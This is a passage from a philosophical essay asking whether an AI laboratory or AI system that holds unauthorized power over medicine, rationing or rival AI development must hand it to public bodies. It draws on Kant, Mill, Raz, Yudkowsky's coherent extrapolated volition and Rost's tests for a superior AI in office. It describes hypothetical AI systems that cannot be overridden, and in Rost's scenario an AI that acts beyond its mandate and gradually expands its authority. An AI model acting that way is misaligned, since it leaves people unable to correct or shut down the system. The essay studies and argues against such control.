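Even if the laboratory acquired its power in a state of nature, it must still show that people generally considered this way of acquiring power lawful. The king can point to centuries of treaties, dowries and sales between European dynasties. People generally accept that a laboratory can own computers and keep its software secret, but there is no comparable agreement that whoever builds the most capable AI system may decide who else can build one. Lazar, Stanger and others disputed the laboratories' authority well before any laboratory had that much control.

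The laboratory might wait for opinion to change, and after ten years most governments might accept its control as normal. But Kant refers to what people thought at the time of the acquisition, and governments that depend on the laboratory's system may keep quiet because they fear losing access.

It is also unclear whose opinion counts. In the case of the duchy, Kant mentions only the opinion of states, and nobody seems to have asked the duchy's inhabitants. When he discusses the colonies, he complains that Europeans treated the lands they discovered as belonging to no one, because the inhabitants "counted as nothing to them" (8:358). European powers widely recognized one another's colonial claims, but Kant does not treat this recognition as a defense. It seems to follow that an agreement among a few powerful governments would not make the laboratory's possession honest toward everyone else.

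### Inside, outside, or both

People who want the steward to give up its power at once and people who would let it wait can agree on most of what Kant says. They disagree about whether the steward acts inside a rightful condition. If it does, like the company in the domestic case, it has no reason to wait. If it doesn't, then on Brecher's reading it has a narrow license to use force to establish law.

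The machine case is harder to classify. Nobody seized power when the governments installed the rationing system, but it has had no authorization since the war ended. Parliaments and courts still sit, which suggests that the system acts inside a rightful condition and that its control should end immediately. But Kant thinks law needs power behind it, and no court can enforce a ruling about food if nobody can override the system. One could say that the countries are still in a rightful condition in most respects but have returned to a state of nature for food. Even so, the system acquired its power while public authority was intact, so on Kant's test the milder rule would not apply.

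The laboratory in the global case also acts under both conditions. It has offices in some country, and a judge there can order it to obey the law. Toward its fellow citizens, it is in the same position as the company with the hospital beds. But its home government can't authorize it to rule Kenyans. Lazar says of delegated authority in general that an institution's approval seems morally irrelevant to people who do not belong to it. Handing the whole system to the home government would therefore not end the problem for Kenyans, because a foreign state would then rule them instead of a foreign company.

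Part of the laboratory's power can go to existing authorities right away. Kenya's parliament can decide how Kenyan hospitals use the system, and India's can decide for Indian ones. The demand to give up power at once is convincing for powers that can be divided this way. It is less convincing for the decision about whether anyone may build a rival system, because if each country decided separately, a single one could undo what all the others had agreed. No existing body can make that decision for everyone affected. If Kant's permission covers an unauthorized AI steward at all, it covers only this decision, and only while the laboratory is helping to create a body that can take it over.

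## The view that good results can justify keeping control

When critics tell a laboratory to help create its own replacement, it can admit that nobody authorized it but argue that it should stay in control because it governs better than its successor would. This argument is simpler than claiming that it acquired its power honestly.

Suppose the laboratory's AI system divides a scarce medicine among forty countries, and fewer patients die than when each government bid for its own supply. The countries have set up a common agency that could take over next month, but its staff are inexperienced, and the laboratory expects two thousand more deaths in the agency's first year. If good results can justify power, preventing those deaths is a reason for the laboratory to keep control, and how it gained that control hardly matters.

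### Doing better by obeying

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz revisits his service conception, the theory that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Under its main condition, the normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by following your own judgment.

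The rationing system could have met this condition during the war. Every family had reason to leave enough food for the others, but no family knew how much the others needed. If each had taken what seemed fair, the shops might have been empty by Wednesday. Families that treated the ration as settled did what they already had reason to do, whether or not they had voted for the system or liked it.

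Raz's second condition is that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. An AI system might pick better spouses than people pick for themselves, but it would not gain authority over marriage. One could extend this to constitutions and say that a people should choose its own even if it chooses badly. That would bring Raz's theory much closer to Kant's.

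Critics think Raz's conditions count too many rulers as legitimate. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* reports his objection that Raz cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. A laboratory with an excellent AI system could be such a dictator.

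Stephen Darwall objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for giving someone authority. You might do better if your neighbor, a retired accountant, managed your savings, but that doesn't give her the right to fine you for buying a boat. Raz also considers a more moderate objection, that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and asks whether consent or membership in a community could create one. The laboratory has neither with most of the forty countries.

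*Raz on Authority and Democracy* describes a further obstacle for any theory based on results. Political power involves coercion, and many philosophers think that coercion must be justifiable, at least in principle, to every individual. A woman who would have received the medicine under the agency's rules, but doesn't under the laboratory's, may not accept a fall in total deaths as a justification.

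Even if Raz can answer these objections, his test doesn't settle whether the laboratory should stay in control. To apply it, we compare following the laboratory with following one's own judgment, but the forty countries want to follow the agency. To justify keeping control, the laboratory needs a view on which the better government has the better claim to govern.

Richard Arneson holds in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, an unsigned summary of his reasoning, traces this view to the premise that only results can justify a right that gives someone significant power over other people's lives. Arneson uses this premise against the idea that everyone has a basic right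 to a vote, but it applies just as well to a laboratory that claims control of an AI system because it built it.

Arneson's test is also harder for the laboratory to pass than it looks. He judges a government by how it works over time, so a bad first year may count for little if the agency does well for the next thirty. The laboratory must do better than every feasible alternative, and one alternative is to lend the agency its engineers for a year and then give up control. If that would save the two thousand patients, their lives are no reason for the laboratory to keep control. The laboratory's argument would be weaker still if the agency's staff were inexperienced because the laboratory had hired everyone who knew the work.

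The political scientist Samuel Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, defends democratic institutions as the least dangerous political order because a single group is least likely to capture them and use them only for its own interests. This argument also appeals to results. The laboratory's directors may be conscientious, but they will retire, and whoever buys the company after that will control the medicine for forty countries.

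### Mill's good despot

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill also judged governments by their results, and he thought that in a fairly advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he first points out that a good despot would have to follow the work of every branch of government in every district, with no more hours in the day than a laborer has.

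An advanced AI system might overcome this difficulty, but Mill's argument does not depend on it. He imagines one man of superhuman mental activity managing everything for a passive people. Few people think about public affairs if their thoughts can have no effect, so Mill argues that these people would come to care only about their private comforts and lose their moral and political capacities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy lists this effect on character as one of three advantages Mill saw in democratic lawmaking. The others are that lawmakers have to consider more people's interests and that they make better-informed decisions. A count of deaths therefore leaves out some of the results. If the laboratory makes good decisions for thirty years, forty health ministries may lose the ability to make their own.

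Mill nevertheless accepts temporary dictatorship in extreme emergencies. He says that free nations once chose to grant such power, and that accepting it is excusable only if the dictator uses all of it to remove obstacles to the nation's freedom. His examples are Solon and Pittacus. The Athenians gave Solon special powers around 594 BC. He canceled debts, freed people whose creditors had enslaved them and, according to tradition, then left the city for ten years. Pittacus ruled the Greek city of Mytilene for about ten years and resigned.

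A view based on results may justify control only for a limited time. The dictator whose excuse is that he is making the people able to govern themselves loses that excuse once they can. The AI laboratory could adopt the same aim, although no nation chose it for the task.

This end point is weak because the ruler can always find one more obstacle. Mill's own career illustrates the danger. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and when the British government moved to end the company's rule in India in 1858, he drafted the company's petition against the move. India became independent only in 1947, after decades of campaigning by Indians.

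Mill set a condition that makes this abuse harder. The Fraser Institute's *Mill's Considerations on Representative Government* (2023) quotes his remark that a people may be unprepared for good institutions, but that "to kindle a desire for them" is a necessary part of the preparation. By this standard, a laboratory that thinks the forty countries are not ready for a common agency should campaign for one.

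### What people would want on reflection

An AI system might also try to find out what people want instead of relying on its makers' idea of what is good for them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that a future superintelligent AI begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.

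Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to get box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition in a similar but far more complicated way, and act where the results strongly agreed. If the results were too chaotic to predict, it would leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down.

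This procedure is only a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated volition might favor a different AI, a legislature or a constitution, and the AI would then replace itself with that. If people did not want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI would shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky wrote on the SL4 mailing list that the collective volition may choose to write some code other than a friendly AI.

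He tried to keep the first procedure replaceable. He had proposed that the AI should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, but two days later he decided that such rules might not belong in the first procedure because they could make it too hard to change. He also expected a gradual shift to direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions to match what they would want on reflection.

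Mill's dictator has to choose to leave, whereas this AI would have a built-in way to give up control. But it would still use its own model of people to judge whether they were ready to vote. Yudkowsky denied that the programmers deserved a larger vote than anyone else, but he admitted that their choice of starting point could affect the outcome.

Yudkowsky has since argued against trying coherent extrapolated volition with the first very powerful AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he calls it unworkable on a first try because human values are too complicated to teach a system without practice. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online article last updated in 2023, he still presents it as the ideal for a superintelligence that people can align perfectly. But he recommends that the first AI carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger. People could agree in advance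 to pursue coherent extrapolated volition next.

The article also describes a safeguard in case most of humanity turns out to want something terrible, such as owning artificial people as slaves. The extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would determine whether the result for everyone is accepted or rejected. This would give the contributors a veto that nobody else had given them.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one method of combining people's wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a kind of parliament in which different views bargain with one another, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, while any other dictator would create heaven for all. If heaven is worth 1 and hell is worth −100, a breakdown in the talks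 is worth this much to the other 99 percent:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent could demand the whole future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal.

### Kant on paternal government

Kant rejects even the kindest paternal government as the worst despotism because it leaves its subjects with no rights. They have to wait for the head of state to judge how they should be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all ("Theory and Practice," 8:290–291).

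Kant and Mill both object to making people passive. Mill thinks passivity damages their minds and characters, and evidence could prove him wrong. Kant says that nobody may force me to be happy in his way, so on his view the laboratory would wrong its patients even if thirty years of its rule left them as lively and public-spirited as ever.

The laboratory could reply that it has no theory of happiness and merely keeps people alive, which nearly all of them want. This is a fair point. Later in the same essay (8:298), Kant allows laws that aim at prosperity as a means of securing the rightful condition, especially against foreign enemies, so a public agency could distribute medicine. But the laboratory would be claiming a right to rule on the basis of its good results, and the patients would still depend on its kindness, since it could change the rules at any time and nobody could stop it.

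Coherent extrapolated volition seems less paternal, because the AI would get its idea of a good life from people themselves. It also resembles Kant's original contract, but that contract is a test for a lawgiver who already has public authority. Predicting what other people would consent to does not give anyone that authority.

Yudkowsky shares some of this worry about humans. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, one shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, which might predict Fred much better than a politician could. A better prediction would not satisfy Kant, because Fred is free only if his own decision counts, even a bad one.

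### Preventing extinction

A steward who prevents human extinction can answer Kant with an argument he never considered but whose premises he accepts. Dead people have no freedom, and a state can't secure anyone's rights once all its citizens have died. If the laboratory stops a rival's AI system from releasing a virus that would kill everyone, it is using force against an obstacle to freedom, which Kant allows, rather than telling people how to be happy.

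Some of Kant's remarks seem to count against this view. In the Doctrine of Right (6:332), he says that if justice perishes, there is no longer any value in human beings living on the earth. But he is explaining why a court may not spare a condemned criminal who volunteers for dangerous medical experiments. He means that justice may not be traded for other benefits, and he isn't discussing the end of humanity.

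Kant's view of necessity (6:235–236) is more relevant. After a shipwreck, a man pushes someone else off a plank to save his own life. Kant says no law could punish him, because the threat of execution later can't outweigh the fear of drowning now. But the act is still wrong. A laboratory that let one country's patients die to save everyone else would resemble the man on the plank. If it disabled the rival's system, it would be more like a passenger who stops someone from drilling holes in the ship.

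The argument from extinction therefore justifies much less than permanent control. It justifies force only against the source of the danger, and only as much as the danger requires. It does not justify letting the laboratory keep allocating medicine. The danger must also be serious, because if any risk above zero were enough, a steward could always claim an emergency.

### After the emergency

While the danger lasts, a follower of Kant and someone who judges by results could both tell the laboratory to disable the rival's system if no public authority can act in time. Neither would have to let the laboratory use the crisis to take over courts or schools. Both could also accept Mill's rule that a dictator may use emergency power only to remove obstacles to freedom.

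Defenders of results and Kantians may disagree a year later, once the danger has passed and the common agency is ready. If the laboratory would still save more lives, even over thirty years and after counting the effects on people's characters, a consistent defender of results would have to let it keep control of the medicine. A Kantian would have to tell it to hand the medicine over, even though the agency's mistakes would kill some patients. People who side with Kant should admit that this is a serious drawback.

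The two views will conflict less often than this suggests. Like the health ministry that takes over hospital admissions, the agency can keep the system and its engineers at work. It should then get much the same results, and the laboratory would lose only the final say. The views conflict only if the results would get worse without the laboratory's final say, for example because the agency would replace the laboratory's rules with worse ones. Even then, Kant would let the agency decide, because a public authority that may make only the decisions the laboratory approves of has no real authority.

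The question of control is harder for both sides if the danger never fully passes. If computers keep getting cheaper, someone might always be about to build another lethal system. Those who think good results can justify keeping control might then let the laboratory keep it indefinitely. A Kantian can agree that somebody has to keep watch, but argue that a permanent danger calls for a permanent public office. On this view, averting the first danger doesn't give the laboratory a right to run that office indefinitely.

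## Whether reform requires the steward's replacement

A laboratory could accept that guarding against dangerous AI systems is a job for a permanent public office and still hope to hold that office itself. It might promise to publish its rules, hear complaints and govern much as an elected assembly would, while keeping the same directors in charge. Kant allowed kings to do something similar. If he allowed it indefinitely, an AI steward might be able to fulfil its duty of reform without ever giving up control.

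### Republican government under a king

Kant allows for kings because he distinguishes who holds supreme power, which he calls the form of sovereignty, from how they use it, which he calls the form of government (8:352–353). A monarchy or an aristocracy can be republican or despotic. Kant holds that democracy, in the strict sense of everyone ruling directly, is always despotic, because "all" decide about one person, and if necessary against him, even though he is one of them and disagrees. He says that how a state governs matters incomparably more to the people than who holds power. For instance, a printer may be safer under a king whose courts apply published laws than under a crowd that can ban his newspaper by a show of hands.

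Kant also thinks that a state with fewer rulers is easier to reform. A monarchy can become a republic gradually, an aristocracy has more difficulty, and a democracy can do it only through violent revolution. By this reasoning, a laboratory controlled by five directors might be easier to reform than one controlled by many people.

Kant is right to write only that Frederick II "at least said" he was the state's highest servant. Frederick restricted torture within days of taking the throne and ordered work on a new legal code. But in 1779, when judges ruled against a miller named Arnold, he decided that they had favored a nobleman and sent several of them to prison. Even after respecting the separation of powers for years, he could suddenly ignore it.

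In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant says that monarchs have a duty to treat the people according to laws that a people of mature reason would give itself, even though monarchs do not literally ask for its consent (7:91). A passage in the Doctrine of Right (6:321–322) also seems to protect the monarch's position, since Kant says there that reform should affect only the executive power, not the legislative.

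According to these passages, it is enough for now to govern in a republican manner. The laboratory would work out which rules the people affected could agree to, let one department write them and another apply them, and keep its directors. But this arrangement is provisional. In the sentence from *The Conflict of the Faculties*, Kant also says that it is a duty to enter a republican constitution, and that monarchs have the duty to govern in a republican manner "provisionally" because such a constitution will not come about soon.

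### Good emperors and their heirs

In a note at 8:353, Kant gives one reason why good conduct is not enough. The journalist Jacques Mallet du Pan had endorsed Alexander Pope's line that only fools argue about forms of government, since the best-administered one is best. Kant replies that examples of good government prove nothing about the constitution. Titus and Marcus Aurelius ruled Rome as well as anyone, but Titus left the empire to Domitian and Marcus Aurelius left it to Commodus, both notorious for cruelty. People knew early on that the two heirs were unfit, and a good constitution would have kept them from power.

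In a more recent example, Frederick's nephew succeeded him in 1786 and tightened religious censorship. In 1794 the new king's government reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion, and Kant promised to stop publishing on the subject. He printed the correspondence in the preface to *The Conflict of the Faculties* after the king died.

A company is even more exposed to this problem than a hereditary monarchy. Kant points out that a foreign king who inherits a state's throne becomes its ruler without acquiring the state (8:344). Someone who buys a laboratory does acquire it, along with its power over other people.

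### A representative republic

In the Doctrine of Right (6:340–341), Kant requires the old forms of state to dissolve eventually into a true republic, which he says can only be a representative system of the people, in which citizens look after their rights through their deputies. A king who rules kindly for the rest of his life but leaves the constitution unchanged has therefore done only part of his duty.

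Scholars disagree about how democratic this republic is. Caranti, in *Why Does Kant Think that Democracy Is Necessarily Despotic*, finds that Kant softened his 1795 attack on democracy in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, and draws on Kant's work to construct the ideal of a democratic republic without despotic tendencies. Welsch (2022) objects that for two centuries readers have misread the sentence about the true republic as enthusiastic support for the French theory of representative government, and have overlooked Kant's sharp criticism of representative democracy.

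Some of that criticism concerns members of parliament who want posts in the army, the navy and the civil service for themselves and their families (6:319–320). Because a minister hands out these posts, the members are always ready to do what the government wants, and the people only imagine that their deputies limit its power. But this complaint gives a ruler no reason to do without deputies. If Welsch is right, it is less certain that Kant wanted a modern elected parliament, but it would not follow that he wanted a private company to rule in its place.

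### What Louis XVI gave away

Kant discusses one real transfer of power in the same section (6:341). By 1789, the French crown could no longer manage its debts, and Louis XVI summoned the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had last met in 1614. In June, the commoners' deputies declared themselves the National Assembly.

Without naming Louis, Kant says that a powerful ruler of the time made a serious error of judgment by letting the people share out the burden of the state's debts as they saw fit. Control over taxes gave them control over the government too, since they had to be able to stop it from borrowing more for luxuries or war. The king's sovereignty disappeared and passed to the people, rather than being suspended while the deputies dealt with the debt.

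Kant says that even if the deputies had tacitly promised to fix the finances and then return power to the king, as a royalist might argue, the contract would be void. It would make the people the supreme lawmaker while binding them to obey someone else's claim to make the laws. A new republic therefore need not return power to people who could undo all its institutions at will.

This account is also convenient for Kant, because it lets him welcome the outcome of 1789 without approving of rebellion. The passage shows that a ruler can lose sovereignty without a rebellion and has no right to get it back afterward. But Kant calls what Louis did a mistake, so the passage does not establish that a king has a duty to summon an assembly and lose his throne.

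Suppose the laboratory in the global case cannot agree with forty countries on who should pay when its AI system causes damage, so it invites them to a congress and lets the congress make binding rules on payment and safety. A year later the rules prove expensive, and the laboratory announces that the congress was only ever advisory. By Kant's reasoning the announcement comes too late, and the laboratory's position is weaker than the king's because it never had sovereignty. The comparison is imperfect because the Estates General represented a people who already lived under common laws, while the congress represents governments, some of which may not represent anyone. If the laboratory had asked the congress only for advice, it would have transferred nothing.

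### Reform from the top down

In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (7:92–93), Kant says people can expect progress to come from the top down. He doubts that families and schools alone can educate people into good citizens. The state would have to plan their education, stick to the plan, and reform itself from time to time, by evolution instead of revolution. In a note he adds that coming closer to the ideal constitution is a duty of the head of state, not of the citizens.

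Kant is saying who should start reform. This doesn't imply that an AI steward should direct its own reform for as long as the reform takes, because someone who starts a reform can end up without power. Kant also sees difficulties in his own proposal. The people who are to educate everyone else need educating themselves, and governments spend on war the money that schools would need. He ends up hoping for help from providence, and mainly asks rulers to make war more humane, then rarer, and finally to give up wars of aggression.

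A laboratory that designs its own reform faces the same difficulty, since its judgment about how much power to keep is part of what needs correcting. Moreover, in a working state, parliament holds the highest authority, including over the company that controls the hospital beds.

### Better conduct, a public office, or dissolution

A steward's reform could end in three ways, and Kant's texts support a different judgment on each. The steward could improve its conduct and keep the final say. It could become a public office, with a public authority making its rules and appointing and dismissing the people who run it. Or it could dissolve, and a new body could take over its work.

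In the Doctrine of Right, Kant says that the lawmaker can remove the head of the executive or reform his administration (6:317). He also says that the sovereign should own no private estates (6:323–324). A sovereign who owned estates could keep extending them until he owned all the land, and no independent judge could settle a boundary dispute between him and a neighbor. The same reasoning seems to apply to an agency that decides who may build advanced AI, because if it also sold AI services, it could refuse permits to its competitors. A laboratory that wanted to become such an agency would probably have to give up its business.

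In the domestic case, the company must do more than improve its conduct, because the health ministry can take over the admission rules immediately. Handing them over would satisfy the duty, whether the company stays on as a contractor or the state buys the system. Nothing in Kant requires the company to dissolve. But if parliament prefers to build a new system and end the contract, the company can't object on the grounds that it has reformed.

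The global case leaves more room for better conduct, because no public body can yet decide for everyone whether rival systems may exist. Until one can, the laboratory may be able to do no more than govern this one matter as Kant wanted kings to govern, while helping states create a successor. After that, it could become the successor's technical staff or close down. The states should make that choice, since Kant thinks a ruler may wrong a people by picking its constitution for it, even a better one. The laboratory may offer a draft charter but may not insist on a clause that keeps its directors in office.

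### A board of the steward's own

Many stewards would prefer to appoint a board of respected outsiders and promise to follow its rulings. Kant offers some support for this, because a board that writes the rules while managers apply them separates two powers that a despot combines. But he adds at 8:353 that a government without a representative system is despotic whatever its form, and a board chosen by the company does not represent the patients, who did not pick its members and can't remove them. The members may also hope that the company will give them another term, as the deputies hoped for posts in the navy.

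In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Abiri (2024) shares Lazar's objection to Facebook's Oversight Board and extends it to the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude.

The company could make its board members impossible to dismiss. They would then be independent of the managers, but patients would be subject to a small group that answers to nobody and perhaps chooses its own successors. If parliament instead passed a law that took over the appointments and defined the board's powers, the same people could serve as a public body. They would be no wiser than before, but the patients could now change the law that governs the board.

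### A constitution for AI written by the public

Abiri proposes that the citizens of each country write a constitution like Anthropic's. Every AI model above a certain size or capability would have to be trained on it, whether a government or a company runs the model.

The process has four stages. The government first teaches people what AI does and why its principles matter. Citizens then make proposals in hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, officials and representatives drafts the text, partly in private so that they can bargain and compromise. Finally the draft returns to the public, and a referendum or an elected body approves it. Abiri calls this an hourglass, because many people take part at the beginning and the end and only a few in the middle.

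An AI Court would interpret the resulting constitution, and anyone who thought an AI system had violated it could sue. Abiri gives the example of a lending system that turns down qualified applicants from minority neighborhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. The court's ruling would go into a public collection of precedents. Developers would train later models on this collection, and a model could cite the precedents it had relied on so that people could challenge them. Independent auditors would test the models. The state could fine developers who ignored the constitution or protect those who followed it from some lawsuits.

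For the company with the hospital beds, this would fix the most obvious defect, that a private board writes rules for everyone. It would also give patients a judge who does not work for the company. But Abiri concedes that nobody can keep retraining models already in use, so the court's rulings would mainly improve later models. If the system refuses a woman a bed, she cannot wait for a later model. She would need an ordinary court that could overrule the refusal, which it could do without changing the software. She might still not learn why the system refused her. Abiri expects a public constitution to make the general principles clearer, but says that it does little to explain individual decisions.

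The proposal's aim also differs from Kant's. Abiri is mainly concerned with whether people believe that power over them is rightful, and says that for this purpose, whether citizens think the principles make decisions fairer matters more than whether they do. Kant would not accept this belief as a substitute for rightful power, since subjects can be content with a despot. Still, a process in which citizens propose, ratify and sue gives them real power as well as confidence, so a Kantian could adopt most of it.

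Private companies would keep building and running the models, so the proposal is closer to regulating a company than replacing it. That may be enough for the domestic case, but even there the legal basis could be uncertain. Abiri notes that US courts might treat compulsory training principles as compelled speech, although one could also defend them as protecting public debate.

Abiri's proposal helps less in the global case. He wants each constitution to express the values of a particular community, and admits that international companies may refuse to adapt to each one and that poorer states may be unable to write their own. Forty national constitutions would still not settle whether anyone may build a rival to the laboratory's system. The states would need a common body to decide that. It could borrow Abiri's four stages but would have to find a public larger than any one country's.

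### Whether a machine can owe anything

The rationing system that kept running after the war cannot call a congress or resign, at least not in the way a board of directors can. It has a duty of reform only if it can have duties at all.

In his remark about the great Aeon, Kant says that God is the only being for whom the concept of duty ends (8:350). On this view, if an AI system can have duties at all, no amount of intelligence would release it from them. But Kant assumes that the Aeon is a moral being, and his remark doesn't show whether an AI system is one.

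Kant's duties of right require people to act lawfully, whatever their motives. He even thinks that a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent, since a good constitution would make their selfish aims hold one another in check (8:366). This might suggest that a system without a conscience could be an official. But Kant's devils understand that everyone needs laws, even though each secretly wants an exception for himself, so we can blame a devil who cheats. The rationing system could follow every rule and still be more like a thermostat, which behaves as its owner requires but has no duties.

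The governments that installed the system keep their duties whether or not the system has any, just as a king who appoints a capable minister keeps his own. Kant accepts the old principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible (8:370), so officials who have lost the means to override the system can't have a duty to switch it off today. They can have a duty to put engineers to work on the problem, to prepare ration lists that clerks could use instead, and to tell the public what has happened. Earlier, when they could still refuse, they also had a duty not to install a system they might be unable to withdraw. These conclusions extend Kant's principle, since he never discussed such a system.

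If the system can also bear a duty, that duty is presumably to cooperate when people try to correct it or shut it down, which AI researchers call corrigibility. Allocating rations more accurately would not fulfill this duty. The system could continue as a tool of the food ministries if they regained control of it and families could appeal its decisions to a human official. If the ministries could not regain control, they would have to shut it down and replace it as soon as they safely could.

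### A public office for a superior AI

An AI system might also hold the public office itself, under a proper law. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests a generous version of this idea, in which a single AI system, far more capable than any human institution, has authority over one defined matter, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human governments decide everything else. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the system's role, and it keeps its mandate only if they renew it regularly. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

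Rost asks whether the arrangement meets six conditions, and treats failure on any one as enough to make it inadequate.

| Condition | What it requires | Result for a far superior AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | An independent body can question and penalize it | Depends on technical progress |
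| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

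The argument that legitimacy fails depends on distinguishing hidden reasoning from reasoning that humans could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might reveal hidden reasoning, but Rost expects a far superior system to owe its advantage to steps that no human mind can take, and citizens can't judge whether such steps justify a decision. Non-domination fails because the system could interfere in people's lives with no effective control over it, even if it never did. People can replace a human institution's officials or narrow their mandate, but this system's power comes from the gap in ability itself, and a legal override may be useless in practice.

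Subsidiarity fails more gradually. Legislatures see how well the system handles treaties and vote to put it in charge of trade too. In a pandemic it acts beyond its mandate, and because it succeeds, everyone approves afterward. Problems also overlap, so there is always a good reason for the system to deal with the next one. Resilience fails because the system has become a single point of failure. Rost thinks independent review of the mandate could help limit this expansion, and several AI systems checking one another could help reduce the risk of collapse.

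Rost also argues that the safeguards would weaken together. A central bank that explains its decisions badly may still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its governor. But when no overseer can judge what the AI system is doing, citizens can't assess its reasons, committees can't question it usefully, and nobody can contest its decisions.

One could object that a test built on democratic theory was bound to fail a superhuman ruler. Rost answers that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions, and that where the AI fails, we should ask whether the fault lies with the AI or with the theory. The first part of the reply is stronger. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six current arrangements, and the ratings do vary, though they are Rost's alone. The American regulator of medical devices gets the top mark for accountability, while even simple sentencing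 software strains legitimacy and non-domination.

Kant would probably put most weight on non-domination, which is close to his idea of freedom as independence from another's choice. But Rost's result does not rule out every AI system in public service. The rationing system might be no more capable than a good logistics department, in which case a ministry could check its work. A far superior system could instead advise while humans decide. Rost cites a Wisconsin court that in 2016 allowed judges to consult sentencing software but not to let it determine the sentence. That works as long as judges can tell when the software is wrong. If ministers signed whatever a superior system recommended because they could not check it, the system would still be making the decisions, and the duty to replace it would remain.

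## How long the steward may delay

A steward can accept that a public body must replace it and still ask for time. The laboratory in the global case has the best reason to ask, since no public body can yet take over its decision about rival AI systems. Kant sets no deadline for creating such a body, but his conditions for justified delay rule out some ways of waiting.

Kant does not let a king who must free a duchy put it off forever, but he does not insist on a calendar date either. He lets a despotic state that risks conquest delay reform "until a more fitting opportunity arises" (8:373), and this permission lasts only as long as the danger. People can check whether such a danger remains, for example by seeing whether a hostile army is still camped on the border. A laboratory that promises to hand over power when "the world is safe" has promised nothing, because people can't check whether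 that has happened. It has to name an event that could actually happen and that other people would recognize.

Kant also rules out delay for the holder's own benefit, because he expects rulers to make sacrifices, so the laboratory may not delay to avoid losing income. Nor may it prolong an obstacle to giving up control. Kant attributes to unscrupulous politicians the maxim *divide et impera*, "divide and rule" (8:375), which means setting other states against one another while seeming to help the weaker ones. A laboratory would be following it if it gave cheap access to countries that stayed out of a common agency, then said it had to stay in charge because the countries could not agree. Even an honest steward may overestimate how long it needs. Kant thinks that holding power inevitably corrupts judgment (8:369), which is why he does not want philosophers to become kings.

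The steward also may not wait without preparing, because reform has to be continuous. Preparation may have to begin before the steward has any power. The moral politician in Kant's appendix corrects a flaw that nobody could have foreseen (8:372), but a laboratory that spends three years building a system to stop all its rivals can foresee that it will hold power nobody gave it. It could use those years to talk to governments. If it doesn't, it has a weak claim to delay for three more years afterward, though this goes beyond what Kant says.

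### Three kinds of timetable

If the date is fixed, the steward hands over power on, say, 1 January 2032, whatever has happened by then. Nobody has to decide whether the successor is ready, so the steward can't gain time by arguing about it. But the successor may be ready two years earlier, or may still have no staff on the day.

A transfer can instead depend on conditions, so that the laboratory might hand over control once a common agency has a charter, trained engineers and a court to hear complaints. In theory this fits Kant best, since the permission he grants lapses when the obstacle is gone. But the laboratory influences how soon that happens, because it decides how many outsiders to train, and it can claim to have found a new obstacle whenever somebody removes an old one.

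A fixed date can be combined with conditions, so that the steward hands over as soon as the conditions are met, and by the final date even if they are not. The successor may still be unready on that date, so the timetable must also specify who would then take over.

### Ten years in Somaliland

Italy lost its African colonies in the Second World War, and the United Nations had to decide their future. At the UN General Assembly's *218th plenary meeting* (1949), delegates discussed placing Italian Somaliland under a trusteeship, in which a foreign state governs a territory under UN supervision. One proposal set a term of 25 years, but Egypt's delegate pointed out that the term was renewable, so the trusteeship might last half a century or even a century. The American delegate Philip Jessup argued that the Somalis, who were mostly herders, could hardly be expected to work out for themselves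 how best to achieve self-government.

The UN General Assembly settled on ten years that November. Its resolution, *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies*, made Italy the administrator, with an advisory council from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines. An earlier version would have made Somaliland independent after ten years unless the Assembly then decided otherwise. Delegates removed this exception, so Somaliland would become independent whatever its condition.

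The draft agreement in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Report of the Committee for Italian Somaliland to the Trusteeship Council* (1950) set an end date for Italy's administration and required Italy to prepare for it. Italy had to give the inhabitants a growing share in government, build up an education system and report to the UN every year. At least 18 months before its administration ended, it had to submit a plan for transferring every function of government. Italy could propose changes to the agreement but could not make them alone.

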